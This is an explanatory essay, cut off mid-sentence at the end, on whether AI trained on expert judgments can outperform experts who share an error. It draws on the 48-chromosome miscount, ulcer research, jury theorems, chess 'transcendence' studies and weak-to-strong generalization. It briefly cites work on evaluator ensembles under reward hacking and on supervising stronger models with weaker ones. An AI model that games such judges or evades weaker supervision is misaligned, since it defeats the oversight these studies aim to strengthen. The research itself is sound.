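# Can AI outperform human experts who share the same error, and what training data would correct it?

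## What does it mean for all the experts to be wrong together?

Most AI systems today learn from people. A language model learns from what people have written, a program that reads X-rays may learn from the grades radiologists gave to older X-rays, and a chatbot learns partly from the scores human reviewers give its answers. Such a system can become more accurate than any one of the people it learned from, because people make different mistakes and many of those mistakes cancel out when the system learns from many people.

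Some mistakes do not cancel out when experts' judgments are combined, because most or all of the experts make them in the same direction. These are *shared errors*. An *independent error* is specific to one expert or one occasion. Adding experts reduces the effect of independent errors but not of shared ones, so a system that learns from experts is liable to learn their shared errors along with their knowledge. Whole fields have made such errors, and a few cases are settled well enough that historians can say what kept the error going and what ended it.

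### A miscount that lasted three decades

From the early 1920s until 1956, biologists taught that a human cell contains 48 chromosomes, when it actually contains 46. The error came mainly from the American zoologist Theophilus Painter, who preserved testicular tissue in wax and cut it into very thin slices, so the chromosomes he saw overlapped and were sometimes in pieces. According to Distillations' *Joe Hin Tjio Counts Chromosomes* (2024), a magazine history of the episode, Painter counted sometimes 46 and sometimes 48, could not decide, and made an educated guess. Balderman and Lichtman (2011), in *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation*, point out that his clearest cells had shown 46. According to Ferguson-Smith (2015), in *History and evolution of cytogenetics*, at least 40 later studies confirmed 48.

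In 1952 the geneticist Tao-Chiuh Hsu discovered by accident that rinsing cells in a dilute salt solution spreads the chromosomes apart, which makes them far easier to count. He still reported 48 chromosomes in 91 of 124 human spleen cells, and the correct 46 in only 11. Two other researchers independently discovered the same treatment that year and also miscounted.

Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan corrected the error at Lund in Sweden. They grew lung cells from four human embryos, cut the dilute rinse to a minute or two to keep the outlines sharp, and added colchicine, which halts cells in mid-division, when chromosomes are most compact. Then they gently pressed the cells flat. Tjio and Levan (1956) reported in *The Chromosome Number of Man* that all but four of 265 dividing cells showed 46 chromosomes. They declined to generalise to the whole species until somebody had checked the cells that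 form sperm. Charles Ford and John Hamerton did so within the year and found 23, the half-set expected from a full set of 46. Hsu published a correction in 1957.

So better preparations and a repeat in a different tissue ended the error. But earlier evidence had already shown the right number. Tjio and Levan remarked that an excellent photograph of Hsu's, printed in a 1953 book, agreed better with 46 than with 48, as did many older published pictures. They also learned that a Swedish team had repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes in liver cells, but had broken off the study the previous spring because it could not find "all the 48". Levan had earlier come across a single cell with 48 in a long-kept culture and had understandably taken it for the normal one.

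### Why more experts do not help

Averaging many people's judgments tends to cancel independent errors, but not an error they all share. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton described a competition in which hundreds of people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198 (Kucharski, *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*). The guessers' errors were mostly independent, so they cancelled out.

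Now change the story. Every appraiser measures the animal's girth and looks up the weight in the same printed table, and the table runs 10 kilograms heavy. Each estimate is then the true weight, plus a common bias b = 10, plus a personal slip that averages zero and has a spread (standard deviation) of σ = 20. Averaging n estimates does nothing to b, since everybody has it. The slips do average out, and if they are independent their variance falls to σ²/n. The slips are as likely to offset the bias as to add to it, so the two parts simply sum:

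expected squared error of the average = b² + σ²/n

The square root of this quantity is a fair measure of the typical error, in kilograms.

| Appraisers averaged | Typical error with the faulty table (b = 10) | Typical error with a sound table (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 20 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 10.2 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 10.002 | 0.2 |

Adding more appraisers cannot bring the expected error of their average below 10 kilograms. This shared error is dangerous because the appraisers cannot detect it from their own estimates. Adding 10 kilograms to every estimate leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the appraisers' agreement tells us nothing about b. A statistician who knew only the hundred estimates would calculate a standard error of 2 kilograms for their average and be quite confident in it, even though the true value would be five standard errors away.

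With yes-or-no questions, the effect is worse than a floor, because adding experts can make the majority more likely to be wrong. Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, holds that if voters judge independently and each is more likely right than wrong, a large enough majority is almost certainly right. If each is more likely wrong, the majority is almost certainly wrong. Suppose the ox weighs 995 kilograms and appraisers are asked whether it weighs more than 1,000. With the faulty table, and slips that follow a bell curve, each appraiser wrongly answers yes about 60% of the time, and a majority of 101 appraisers is wrong about 98% of the time.

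Real experts often share only part of their bias. Arbuzov (2026) gives a formula for this case in *Decision System Engineering*. When the biases of k judges correlate at ρ, the panel removes bias as well as k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent judges would. Twelve judges with such similar training that ρ = 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent judges. Their random noise still falls to 0.29 of one judge's, so the panel is much more consistent than a single member but nearly as biased. These results come from a model, not from measurements. By the same formula, if the errors of the 40 studies that confirmed the chromosome number correlated at 0.9, those studies were also equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Arbuzov applies the formula to panels of language models that grade other models' work, since the errors of different models are correlated as well.

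### Where shared errors come from

Experts can go wrong together because they all lack the same fact. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, start from the observation that jurors do not see the crime itself, only a shared body of evidence, so their votes depend on the truth only through that evidence. If the evidence is misleading, additional jurors will be misled too, even if no juror influences another. The lecture slides *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* give the example of economic advisers in 2007, just before the financial crisis. Even advisers who never spoke to one another would have been looking at the same apparently safe bank balance sheets and relying on the same theoretical assumptions. The forecasting paper *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) addresses the same problem for numerical estimates. It proposes asking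 each judge to predict the other judges' estimates, then shifting the average estimate away from those predictions, which can help only if some judges know something the others do not.

A shared instrument or method has the same effect, as with the appraisers' table. In a real case from 1954, the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people. But his staining method was unsuited to spiral bacteria, and one of these, *Helicobacter pylori*, turned out to cause most stomach ulcers. Examining twice as many people with the same stain would have made his finding look stronger without making it more accurate.

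Experts can share an error without any of them being foolish. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer published and found that researchers had already largely dropped the bacterial explanation of ulcers, although Palmer is usually blamed for the thirty years in which medicine ignored it. Researchers dropped it because earlier advocates had blamed the wrong microbes, nobody could replicate their results, and treatments that reduced stomach acid seemed to work.

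Deference can also lead experts to share an error. Once 48 stood in the textbooks, several scientists who counted 46 assumed that their own technique was at fault, according to Balderman and Lichtman. This was sensible for each of them, since a single count that contradicts dozens of published ones is usually wrong. But a scientist who discards a discrepant result, or recounts until it fits, adds an apparent confirmation that isn't based on the cells on the slide. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier experiments that show a milder form of this effect, in which people who can see one another's estimates give more correlated ones and the group's accuracy can fall.

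How much deference contributed to the chromosome error is debatable. Distillations attributes most of the error to Painter's authority, and the old photographs support that, but the early slides were also hard to read. *Counting human chromosomes before 1960* gives an account in between, in which researchers kept counting 48 even with the new techniques, until they had learned from the new images what to look for.

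### Missing facts and missing conclusions

Whether a machine can correct a shared error depends heavily on whether the correction was already implicit in what people knew. An *inference gap* is a conclusion that follows from facts already on record but that nobody has drawn, so careful thought can close it. An *information gap* is a fact needed for the right answer that is missing from the experts' knowledge or the training data, so somebody has to go and find it.

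The appraisers' table could have either problem. If the printer made an arithmetic error, anyone who recalculates the table from its own formula will find it without having to weigh an ox. If the formula is correct for one breed and the appraisers are using it on another, the recalculation will match the table, but the estimates will still be 10 kilograms too high, and only weighing the oxen will reveal the error.

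Actual cases tend to be mixtures. By 1953 the chromosome error was partly an inference gap, because good published photographs disagreed with the textbooks, though they justified doubt more than certainty. The parts of the ulcer error are easier to separate. Two researchers had already warned in print that stains like Palmer's were unsuitable, and Palmer cited them, so a careful reader in 1954 could have concluded that his negative result proved little. But no reader could have concluded that killing the bacteria cures the disease. That took new work, which the Nobel Assembly (2005) summarised when it awarded Robin Warren and Barry Marshall the prize in medicine. Warren and Marshall studied biopsies from 100 patients, grew the unknown bacterium in culture, and found it in almost everyone with an ulcer or an inflamed stomach. With others, they then showed that patients were cured only when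 treatment eradicated the bacterium.

### What "outperforming experts" can mean

The phrase covers three achievements, and evidence for one of them often gets passed off as evidence for another.

The most modest way to outperform the experts is to beat each of them individually. A program that only reproduced the average of the hundred appraisers would have a typical error of 10.2 kilograms, against 22.4 for any one of them, though it would keep all of their bias. Davis-Stober and colleagues found this pattern in data from a sports betting experiment in which the experimenters manipulated the information people received to bias their predictions. The crowd was not particularly accurate, but it was still more accurate than its individual members.

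Beating the *consensus* over a whole set of questions is harder. The consensus is the answer that most experts give or the average of their estimates. A program can still beat it without correcting the shared error, because the consensus in such a comparison often comes from a small panel. Four appraisers together have a typical error of 14.1 kilograms. A program that has learned from thousands of appraisers has a typical error close to 10 kilograms, so it beats the panel comfortably even though it shares their error.

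The achievement at issue in the chromosome and ulcer cases is being right where the consensus is wrong. To count, a system has to do this reliably, because a single correct answer is weak evidence. If the appraisers' individual errors follow a bell curve, about one in three will land nearer the true weight of a given ox than the average of the hundred does, because an error on the light side offsets the table's overestimate. Nobody could say beforehand which appraisers will do so, and on the next ox it will be different ones.

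The choice of benchmark can hide the difference altogether. Kucharski discusses 58,000 Reddit comments that human annotators had tagged with emotions. A tag entered the answer key if at least two annotators chose it. A language model trained on the key matched it better than 87% of the annotators did. But for one comment, all five annotators had given different answers, and the key recorded "approval", which only two of them had included. The model had learned the rule for combining tags, and its score doesn't measure whether it could tell what the writers felt. In the same way, a program that gave every ox its exact weight would appear to be off by 10 kilograms if it were graded against the appraisers' estimates.

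### Four things a model can learn from

Whether a system inherits a shared error depends heavily on what its training rewards, and four kinds of signal recur in the evidence.

In *imitation training*, a model learns to reproduce what people wrote, chose or labelled. The target is often an *expert label*, an answer based on a person's judgment, such as a radiologist's grade. If the experts consistently overestimate a weight by 10 kilograms, training rewards the model for making the same error.

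When a model is trained on human ratings, it proposes answers and people score them. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, who research learning by trial and error, call this "prejudgement", because the expert approves or rejects an action before anyone has seen what it leads to. They argue that relying on it usually puts a ceiling on performance, since a system cannot discover a better strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They offer no experiment to support this point, and the ceiling is probably higher than it sounds, because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced. But this ability fails when the raters share an error, so appraisers who trust the table will mark down the correct weight.

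An *outcome label* is an answer supplied by what happened, such as whether a patient went on to have a heart attack. Silver and Sutton usefully distinguish a person reporting whether a cake tasted good, which is a consequence of baking it, from an expert judging the recipe. In *Experts know less than they like to think*, Harford (2026) describes how some experts wrote during the Covid-19 pandemic to warn that the steroid dexamethasone was so dangerous to Covid patients that even testing it was unethical. The trial went ahead and found that the drug greatly helped patients on ventilators. Outcomes can also mislead if one measures the wrong ones. Acid-reducing drugs healed ulcers, but the ulcers frequently came back, so a program rewarded for prompt healing would have learned to prescribe the drugs without treating the bacteria.

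A *checker* is a procedure that tests an answer without relying on expert opinion. The rules of chess determine whether a position is checkmate, and proof-checking software determines whether each step of a formal proof follows from the steps before it. Silver and Sutton describe how AlphaProof, a mathematics program, began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with such software. A proof checker works only from the premises it is given, so it can help close an inference gap but cannot supply a missing fact about oxen or stomachs.

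## How can a model trained on experts beat every one of them, and which errors does it keep?

Imitation training rewards a model for writing what the experts would have written, whether or not they were right. Such a model can still outperform all of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models only on the games of weak chess players, and two of the models played better than any player in their training data. They also worked out mathematically when this can happen.

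Their setting has k experts and a set of questions, such as chess positions. Expert i gives answer y to question x with probability f_i(y|x), since even a good player does not choose the same move every time. A reward function scores the answers, and R(f_i) is the expert's average reward on a test. A model *transcends* its experts if its average reward is higher than the best expert's:

R(model) > max R(f_i)

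So transcendence means beating each expert individually. A model can manage it without ever contradicting the consensus.

### Why a perfect copy falls short

In this setting, an expert picked at random answers each training question, and training penalises the model for having given that answer a low probability. With unlimited data, the model that minimises the penalty is simply the average of the experts, f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x). Its reward is therefore the average of their rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them:

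R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ max R(f_i)

If three players find the best move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, a model that perfectly copies the mixture of their moves finds it 60% of the time, less often than the third player (Proposition 1 of the paper).

A model that draws its answers from f̄ picks one expert's answer at random each time. It doesn't combine the answers as in the ox-weighing example, where averaging made the guesses much more accurate. To beat the best expert, the model has to use the whole distribution at once.

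### Low temperature as a vote

*Low-temperature sampling* is the standard way of doing so. It makes a model favour its most probable answers, by an amount that depends on a number τ, the temperature. Language models usually raise each answer's probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results so that they sum to 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes, and as τ approaches 0 the most probable answer takes all the probability. (The proofs in *Transcendence* use a slightly different formula with the same limit.)

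Suppose two players each find the winning move in a certain position 45% of the time. When they miss it, the first moves a knight and the second pushes a pawn. Each player goes wrong more often than not, but their average gives 45% to the winning move and only 27.5% to each mistake. At temperature τ = 0.5, a model that has learned this average plays the winning move 57% of the time, and at τ = 0.1 almost 99% of the time.

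Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the experts, although the winning answer needs only more support than any other, not more than half. Their Proposition 2 states that a model beats the best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always choosing the most probable answer, which is the experts' most popular one, beats the best expert.

The paper proves that a low-temperature model can beat the experts it was trained on in two cases. In the first (Proposition 3), a single expert knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random from all the possible ones. If there are 30 legal moves and the expert picks at random 90% of the time, the best move has a probability of 13%, against 3% for each of the others, so a low-temperature model always finds it. In the second case (Proposition 4), each expert has mastered one area and answers at random elsewhere.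 With ten such experts and 30 moves, averaging their answers gives the same probabilities. The model then answers perfectly in all ten areas, and it beats every expert as long as the test covers at least two areas.

Both proofs assume that mistakes are spread evenly over the possible answers. If the two players in the earlier example shared a mistake, and both moved the knight 55% of the time, the average would also give 55% to the knight. Sampling at a low temperature would then make the mistake more common. At τ = 0.1 the model would move the knight 88% of the time. As the temperature approached zero, its chance of finding the right move would also approach zero, even though each player finds that move 45% of the time.

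### Weak players, stronger model

The chess experiment used about a billion human games from the website Lichess. Zhang and colleagues trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training data gave each game as a string of text, with no board, rules or player ratings, and the models learned to predict how the text continued. The researchers then rated each model on 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, set to three strengths.

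At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They beat their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not beat its cap at any temperature.

To see where the improvement came from, the researchers used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after different moves in games played by the model capped at 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, with relatively large gains in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players make different blunders.

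They suggest that the third model failed because its training data were not diverse enough. They liken a player rated 1000 to "a noisy 1500 rated player", but say that a player rated 1500 isn't like a noisy 2000. To check this, they measured how widely players' moves varied in the same position, and found less variety in the datasets with higher caps. But they could only measure this in positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, which leaves out most of the middle game. The explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it.

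Low-temperature sampling might remove the blunders that vary between players and leave the ones that most of them make, just as averaging estimates reduces their typical error only as far as the shared bias b. The ratings cannot confirm this, because they don't show whether the remaining mistakes are common among players. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing noise is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

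### Combining experts who know different things

A model can gain from what only some experts know, as well as from cancelling out their mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can beat all its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization.

To study them, the researchers built an artificial world whose facts they controlled. They kept the structure of a real database of facts but replaced the names with fictional ones, so that a language model could not already know the answers. Each simulated expert believed some of the true facts and some false ones, which the researchers made by swapping one name for another of the same type, such as one country for another. The experts "wrote" paragraphs of simple sentences about people and places. The researchers then trained existing language models on these paragraphs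 and asked them to complete the true facts.

*Denoising* is the low-temperature vote described above. In this test, every expert wrote about everything, and their errors were independent. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right at temperature 0, but only about 20% at temperature 1. The vote worked because, for any given fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. If 30 of those 80 had shared a misconception, their wrong answer would have won the vote.

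*Selection* depends on who writes about what. It works if people write more often about subjects they understand, as lawyers do about law. The model then sees mostly good answers on each subject and can learn them all. Abreu and colleagues prove that for two experts, a and b, transcendence requires

E[(r_x(f_a) − r_x(f_b)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

Here r_x is an expert's expected reward on question x, and g is the probability that the expert is the one who wrote about it. In words, experts who are better on a question should also tend to be the ones who write about it. Selection doesn't need a low temperature. If a lawyer and a cryptographer each write only about their own field, a model that simply imitates their writing will do better across the two fields than either of them.

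In the experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model still became almost perfect when there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects. The researchers used a number α to control how strictly experts kept to their subjects. An expert who was right about a share s of an area wrote down a fact from it with probability αs + (1 − α).

The same formula gives a rough idea of when selection can overcome a popular misconception. Suppose 10 of 100 people know the truth about a subject, and the other 90 all believe the same falsehood. At α = 0.8, people who know nothing about a subject write about it a fifth as often as those who know it, so the falsehood outnumbers the truth 18 to 10 in what they write. At α = 0.9, the truth outnumbers the falsehood 10 to 9.

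Selection can correct an error that is common among the public, as long as specialists know better and write enough. It does not help when the specialists share the error. For example, the biologists who wrote most about human chromosomes in the 1930s wrongly counted 48.

*Generalization* most resembles closing an inference gap, because the model has to give an answer that no expert knows. One expert might know where a composer was born, and another might know that country's currency. Abreu and colleagues tested whether a model trained on both could name the currency used in the composer's birthplace. It learned the single facts almost perfectly but combined them correctly only 34% of the time, even after training on 80,000 worked combinations, each within one expert's area. Simple guessing strategies scored 20%. Rewording the training paragraphs in many ways raised the model's score to 37%,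 and letting it write out the intermediate step raised the score to over 60%, since each step was then a fact that some expert had stated.

This shows that a model trained only to imitate can sometimes draw a conclusion that none of its sources drew. But the researchers made the test easier than correcting a real shared error, because the experts in this experiment wrote no false facts and the right conclusion had no popular wrong answer to compete with. They also leave out what they call skill discovery and suggest it for later work.

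### A hundred and one experts with a misconception

By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority vote of a large group of competent voters is almost certainly right, provided that their errors are independent. Denoising also requires independent errors.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), secret voting doesn't guarantee this independence, since voters who never communicate may still rely on the same evidence and methods. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated".

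The theorem's assumptions that voters err independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong are hard to justify together. If we consider each situation separately, fixing everything the voters have in common, including the evidence and the training, their remaining errors may well be independent. But in some of those situations the evidence is misleading, and there the voters are more likely to be wrong than right.

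Suppose 101 experts take a test. On 80% of the questions, which are ordinary, each expert is right 60% of the time. The other 20% involve a common misconception, and each expert is right only 40% of the time. Within each type of question, the experts' errors are independent. A model that has learned how often experts give each answer, and always gives the more frequent one, gives the same answers as a majority vote of the experts.

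| Experts voting | Right on ordinary questions | Right on misconception questions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 56% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 65% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 79% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 80% |

The model trained on 101 experts scores 79% overall, against 56% for each expert. But on the misconception questions it is right only 2% of the time, far less often than any of the experts. Adding more experts brings the overall score closer to 80% and makes the model wrong even more often on the misconception questions.

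The revised theorem of Dietrich and Spiekermann covers this case. They assume only that voters face helpful circumstances at least as often as equally misleading ones. Accuracy then still rises with group size, but towards a limit below 100%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this limit is the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. In the example, the limit is 80%.

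The problem would be hard to notice by comparing the experts in pairs. If one of them gets a randomly chosen question right, the chance that another does too rises only from 56% to 57%. Yet if the experts were independent and right 56% of the time on every question, a majority vote of 101 experts would be right about 89% of the time, and a majority vote of 1,001 almost always. Even when the average correlation is tiny, there can be a group of questions on which nearly every large majority is wrong.

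Correlated errors have also been measured in panels of AI models, where the correlations are usually much stronger. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models classified the same items, and their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Their majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

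Shared errors can persist even as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with one another when they were wrong. We would expect a similar pattern if training removes the independent errors first.

### Two worlds with the same labels

Even a learner more sophisticated than a vote cannot subtract the experts' shared bias if their judgments are all it has. Studying thousands of those judgments to work out how the experts think would not change this, as a simple argument shows.

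Suppose that in World A an ox weighs 500 kilograms and the appraisers' table overstates its weight by 10 kilograms, while in World B the ox weighs 510 kilograms and the table is correct. The appraisers' estimates scatter around 510 with the same spread in both worlds, so a learner that receives only these estimates must give the same answer in both. An answer of 510 would be 10 kilograms too high in World A, and an answer of 500 would be 10 kilograms too low in World B. The best the learner can guarantee is an error of 5 kilograms, by answering 505.

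The argument works for any truth T and shared bias b. If "truth T with bias b" and "truth T + b with no bias" produce identical expert labels, no model, however large or sophisticated, can distinguish the two cases from those labels. More labels only help it estimate T + b more precisely.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that when a panel of AI judges scores other models' answers, the scores alone can't reveal an error that every judge shares. If an answer's true quality were higher by some amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, all the scores would stay the same, and so would the disagreements between judges. They conclude that finding such an error takes either an outside source of information about quality or extra assumptions.

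Statistical models of human labelling run into the same limit. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the label that person i gives to item j on occasion t as

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

where μ_j is the true value, β_j is error caused by the item itself, ρ_i is the person's own tendency, and σ_ijt is momentary noise. Asking more people helps to average out their personal tendencies, and asking them repeatedly does the same for the noise. But the true value and the item's own error are the same for everyone who labels it, so these labels reveal only their sum.

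A learner that broke the tie by preferring the simpler explanation would probably make things worse, since a world in which the experts are right is simpler to describe than one in which they are all wrong by 10 kilograms. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined the related problem of inferring people's goals from their behaviour. One goal pursued with certain biases can explain a person's behaviour as well as a different goal pursued with different biases. They argue that simplicity does not settle which explanation is right, because one that gives the person exactly the opposite goal is about as simple as the reasonable one. Choosing between them requires an assumption that does not come from the behaviour itself.

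### What real text adds

The two-worlds argument applies only if the data would be identical in both worlds. But ordinary text contains much more than experts' verdicts. It may include measurements, such as a livestock scale receipt showing 500 kilograms; arguments, such as a letter explaining that the table was designed for a heavier breed; and dissent from appraisers who no longer trust the table. If such documents are more common in World A than in World B, a model can use them to tell the worlds apart.

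Dissent is often weak evidence that a consensus is wrong, because a correct consensus has critics too. A measurement that doesn't depend on the experts' opinions is much stronger evidence. For example, anyone could have recounted the chromosomes in the photographs that showed 46.

Contradictions can also reveal a shared error without anyone knowing the right answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked pairs of language models to judge opposite claims separately, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. In the remaining cases, at least one model had accepted the false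 claim and rejected the true one. When both models do this, the method can't distinguish their shared error from agreement on the truth.

But a model trained on text that contains the truth won't necessarily assign it a higher probability than the errors. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured how much probability the models gave to the correct solution, compared with all the wrong ones his program could have generated. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

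A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the time when the errors were random, but 49% of the time when they all followed from one consistent false rule, so in that case it showed no preference for the truth. Models with up to three billion parameters gave similar results. When the false rule was more common than the truth, the models favoured it. They preferred the false solution in 72% of the pairs when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were false.

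The exception was a false rule that affected only the first multiplication in each problem. The models preferred the correct answer to that rule, and Krestnikov could not explain why. His models were also tiny by current standards and were not asked to reason about the contradictions. But even in arithmetic, where the correct answer can be worked out from the problem itself, plain imitation gave the models little incentive to work it out when the errors were consistent.

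### Can a student exceed its teachers?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that AI could surpass humans with catastrophic results, argue that training on human writing does not cap a model's ability. They give two main reasons in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The first argument is that a model can learn general skills from people and then apply them faster and with fewer mistakes. Its proponents point to AlphaGo, which learned from human games of Go and surpassed the best players, though it also improved by playing against itself. Part of this argument restates denoising, and the chess results support that part. General skills may do more than denoising, because a model that has learned to check arguments can check one that its teachers accepted too readily. This could close inference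 gaps, but the model still could not tell World A from World B if it had only the appraisers' estimates.

They illustrate their second reason with the sixteenth-century astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets for years but never found the laws that govern them. Johannes Kepler later used the records to show that planets move in ellipses. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has read only texts written up to 1601 and has to predict each position of Mars that Brahe will write down next. To do this well, it has to work out how Mars moves. Training would therefore reward it for understanding something that Brahe did not, even though its only task is to predict what he writes.

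The example is sound, and it is consistent with the two-worlds argument because Brahe's entries are measurements. If Mars moved differently, he would have written different numbers, so the journal contains information about Mars that does not depend on his theories. But the numbers would also include any error in his instruments. If the instruments all pointed slightly to one side, the AI would predict his entries better by reproducing the error than by removing it. It might detect an error that varied from night to night in a way no plausible orbit could explain. A constant shift would be much harder to detect because it would look the same as a slightly rotated sky.

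Researchers have also tested whether a model would find the laws. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that learned to predict the paths of planets very accurately, but tests of what it had learned found little sign of Newton's mechanics, which explains the orbits through forces. Yudkowsky and Soares mention findings of this kind in a note, as evidence that language models were "not quite there yet" when they drafted the page in early 2025.

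Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From Kepler to Newton* that the earlier model's design was largely responsible. They found that the model had divided space into thousands of separate bins and had never properly learned which ones were next to each other. They gave a similar model continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to its training examples so that small prediction errors would not build up. With a long record of past positions, this model predicted by fitting an ellipse, much as Kepler did. When they limited it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of the forces that Newton described.

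This supports the claim that a model trained to predict records can learn laws that aren't written in them, but it also shows that a model can predict accurately without learning those laws. The task was easier than Brahe's in some ways. The data came from simulated orbits, and the coordinates already placed the sun at the centre, whereas Brahe observed from a moving Earth and believed it stood still.

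Suppose that Brahe's journal contained his opinions as well as his measurements. The AI would still get better at predicting the position of Mars by working out how the planets really move. But when it had to predict what he would write about the Earth, training would reward it for saying that the Earth does not move, as Brahe believed, even if the AI had worked out that it does.

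## Can a strong model see through a teacher that is systematically wrong?

A learner that has only the experts' answers cannot correct a bias they all share. But most AI models have learned a great deal before experts teach them a task. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Developers then *fine-tune* it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples. By then the model may already be able to do the task, so the examples may only need to show it which task the developers want. Similarly, someone who reads French well could learn from a poor translator's work that the job is to translate, without picking up the translator's mistakes.

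### A weak model teaching a stronger one

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea by letting one AI model teach another. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes. Then they fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student closes:

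performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

*Weak-to-strong generalization* means the student becomes more accurate than its teacher. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%.

Students recovered some of the gap in almost every test. On 22 text classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of it when taught by a model at the level of GPT-2, which was four years older. On chess puzzles, the share recovered could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest teachers. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, usually recovering only about 10% of the gap.

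The researchers improved some of these results by adding a training term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they differ from the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share on the text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

### When the student copies the mistakes

Burns and colleagues worried that a student might learn to predict its teacher's answers instead of the right ones. With unlimited examples, a student that matched those answers perfectly would repeat the teacher's mistakes and be no more accurate than the teacher.

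A student that was always right would agree with its teacher exactly as often as the teacher was right. The actual students often agreed more than that, so they must have copied some of the teacher's errors. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell, before it had gone through the training data even once. On the text tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct answers, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

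How much a student copies its teacher's errors depends on their pattern as well as their number. The researchers built teachers that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce their answers exactly. The student hardly improved on these teachers. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random to match the teachers' accuracy, the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

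In the most extreme test, each question included an added sentence that gave the teacher's opinion and asked the student for its own. This made copying the teacher trivial. The share of the gap that the student recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% without the confidence term, and from about 80% to about 5% with it.

This matters because human mistakes are probably easy for a language model to copy. Pretraining on human text largely trains the model to imitate people. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, but those teachers were small AI models, which the students had not been pretrained to imitate. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their results may therefore be too optimistic about human teachers.

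They also caution that GPT-4 had probably read answers to similar questions during pretraining. A smaller experiment with photographs avoids this problem. The teacher, an old image classifier called AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. The student had been pretrained on images without labels. It reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. Pretraining can evidently help a student avoid some of its teacher's errors even when the pretraining data doesn't include the answers.

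### Why failing to match the teacher can help

Theorists have since worked out when a student should beat its teacher. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, give the general form of the result:

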